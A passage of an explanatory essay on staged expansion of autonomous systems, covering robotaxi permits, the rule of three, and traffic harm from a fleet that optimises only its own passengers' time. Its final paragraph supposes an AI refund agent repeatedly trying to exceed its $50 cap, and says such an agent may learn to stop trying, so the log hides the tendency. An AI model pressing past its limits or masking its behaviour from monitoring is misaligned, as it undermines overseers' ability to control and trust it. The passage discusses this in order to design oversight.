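The expansion had lasted eleven weeks. No plausible amount of earlier driving would have ruled out a crash of this kind, since even 5 million miles without one would only have shown that such crashes happen less than about once per 1.7 million miles. California limited the harm mainly because it could withdraw permission quickly. To do so, the DMV first had to get accurate information about what the car had done.

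Texas would have had to move more slowly. Its department can suspend an authorisation at once if a company fails to update its documents. But if a vehicle is dangerous, the department must send a notice and give the company a reasonable period to fix the problem, and a suspension takes effect only after a final decision. If the company then asks for a hearing and none takes place within 60 days of that decision, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

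A regulator that can only allow or suspend a whole service may hesitate to act on weak evidence. Halving Cruise's fleet was a useful intermediate step. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would formally let it impose partial restrictions instead of suspending a permit.

### The pressure to expand and the cost of waiting

Driverless cars are expensive to develop, and a company recovers little of that cost by operating in only a few districts. In Germany, *Unterstützung autonome Fahrzeuge in Deutschland zuzulassen ("Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren")* (2025), a lobbying entry by Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, calls for approvals of operating areas to be proportionate and economically workable. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, proposes simpler approvals with fewer duplicate checks so that fleets can grow.

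Removing a duplicate check doesn't necessarily reduce safety. Widening a limit while still relying on the old safety argument is more worrying. Boeing did this when it increased how far MCAS could move the tail.

Limits that are too tight can also cause harm. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If they did equally well in a new area, leaving 10 million miles a year there to human drivers would mean about 30 extra injury crashes a year. But they may not do equally well, because the new area may contain the very conditions in which they do worse.

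Tight limits can also prevent the operator from gathering the evidence needed to widen them. A fleet that drives only 5,000 miles a year in snow would need 600 years to show that it fails there less than once per million miles. To get this evidence sooner, the operator has to drive more in snow, but it can tighten other limits while it does so, for instance by lowering the speed or carrying no passengers.

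A safety driver serves the same purpose. Tageblatt's *Hamburg* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia has begun to offer rides in self-driving minibuses in three Hamburg districts, with a safety driver on board. Every time the driver has to intervene, the company learns about a failure, usually without a crash. This evidence is imperfect, because a nervous driver intervenes unnecessarily and an inattentive one may intervene too late. The city is also considering who else may operate there, and Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern* says that the city's transport authority invited eight companies to discuss the conditions in November 2026.

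The rule of three also gives a rough guide to the size of each stage. After *n* miles without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* per mile, so another *n* miles under the same conditions could bring three failures. A stage ten times as long could bring 30. If three failures would be tolerable but 30 would not, the operator should roughly double its total mileage at each stage.

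### Errors that appear only at scale

Larger stages help find rare failures, whatever their cause. A bad objective can also do harm that depends on the number of vehicles, so a small trial may not reveal it.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet plans its routes to minimise its own passengers' travel time and ignores delays to everyone else. The route planner sends many cars down one side street, which can carry 600 vehicles an hour and already carries 500. Every 100 robotaxis add another 20.

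| Robotaxis in the city | Vehicles an hour on the side street | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 520 | Traffic flows |
| 200 | 540 | Traffic flows |
| 400 | 580 | Traffic flows |
| 800 | 660 | The street jams |

The fleet passes three stages and fails the fourth, although its objective was wrong from the start. Its crash record may stay excellent throughout, so staged expansion reveals the error only if somebody measures traffic on the side street. After the second stage, that person could already have predicted the jam, because every 100 robotaxis add 20 vehicles to the street, which is full when the fleet reaches 500.

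The company could also test for such effects with fewer cars by concentrating them. If it puts its first 100 robotaxis in an eighth of the city, they will be as dense there as 800 would be across the whole city, and a jam would affect far fewer people. But the company would miss effects that depend on the total size of the fleet, such as a bus operator closing routes because too many passengers have switched to robotaxis.

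Those closed routes would also make the expansion hard to reverse. The company can clear a jammed street within an hour by withdrawing its cars, but the bus operator may have sold its buses and lost its drivers. Each stage should therefore last long enough for slow effects to appear. Small stages are also safer because some turning points come without warning, like the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found.

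More experience under a limit helps least when the limit has blocked the actions in question. The refund agent could process another million refunds under its $50 cap, and the owner would still have no trials of a larger one. If the payment system's log shows that the agent has repeatedly tried to refund more than customers paid, the owner has a good reason to keep the cap. A log without such attempts is less informative, because the agent may have learned that the system rejects anything over $50. To get the missing trials, the owner could let the agent propose refunds of up to $100 and have a person approve each one above $50 before it is paid.
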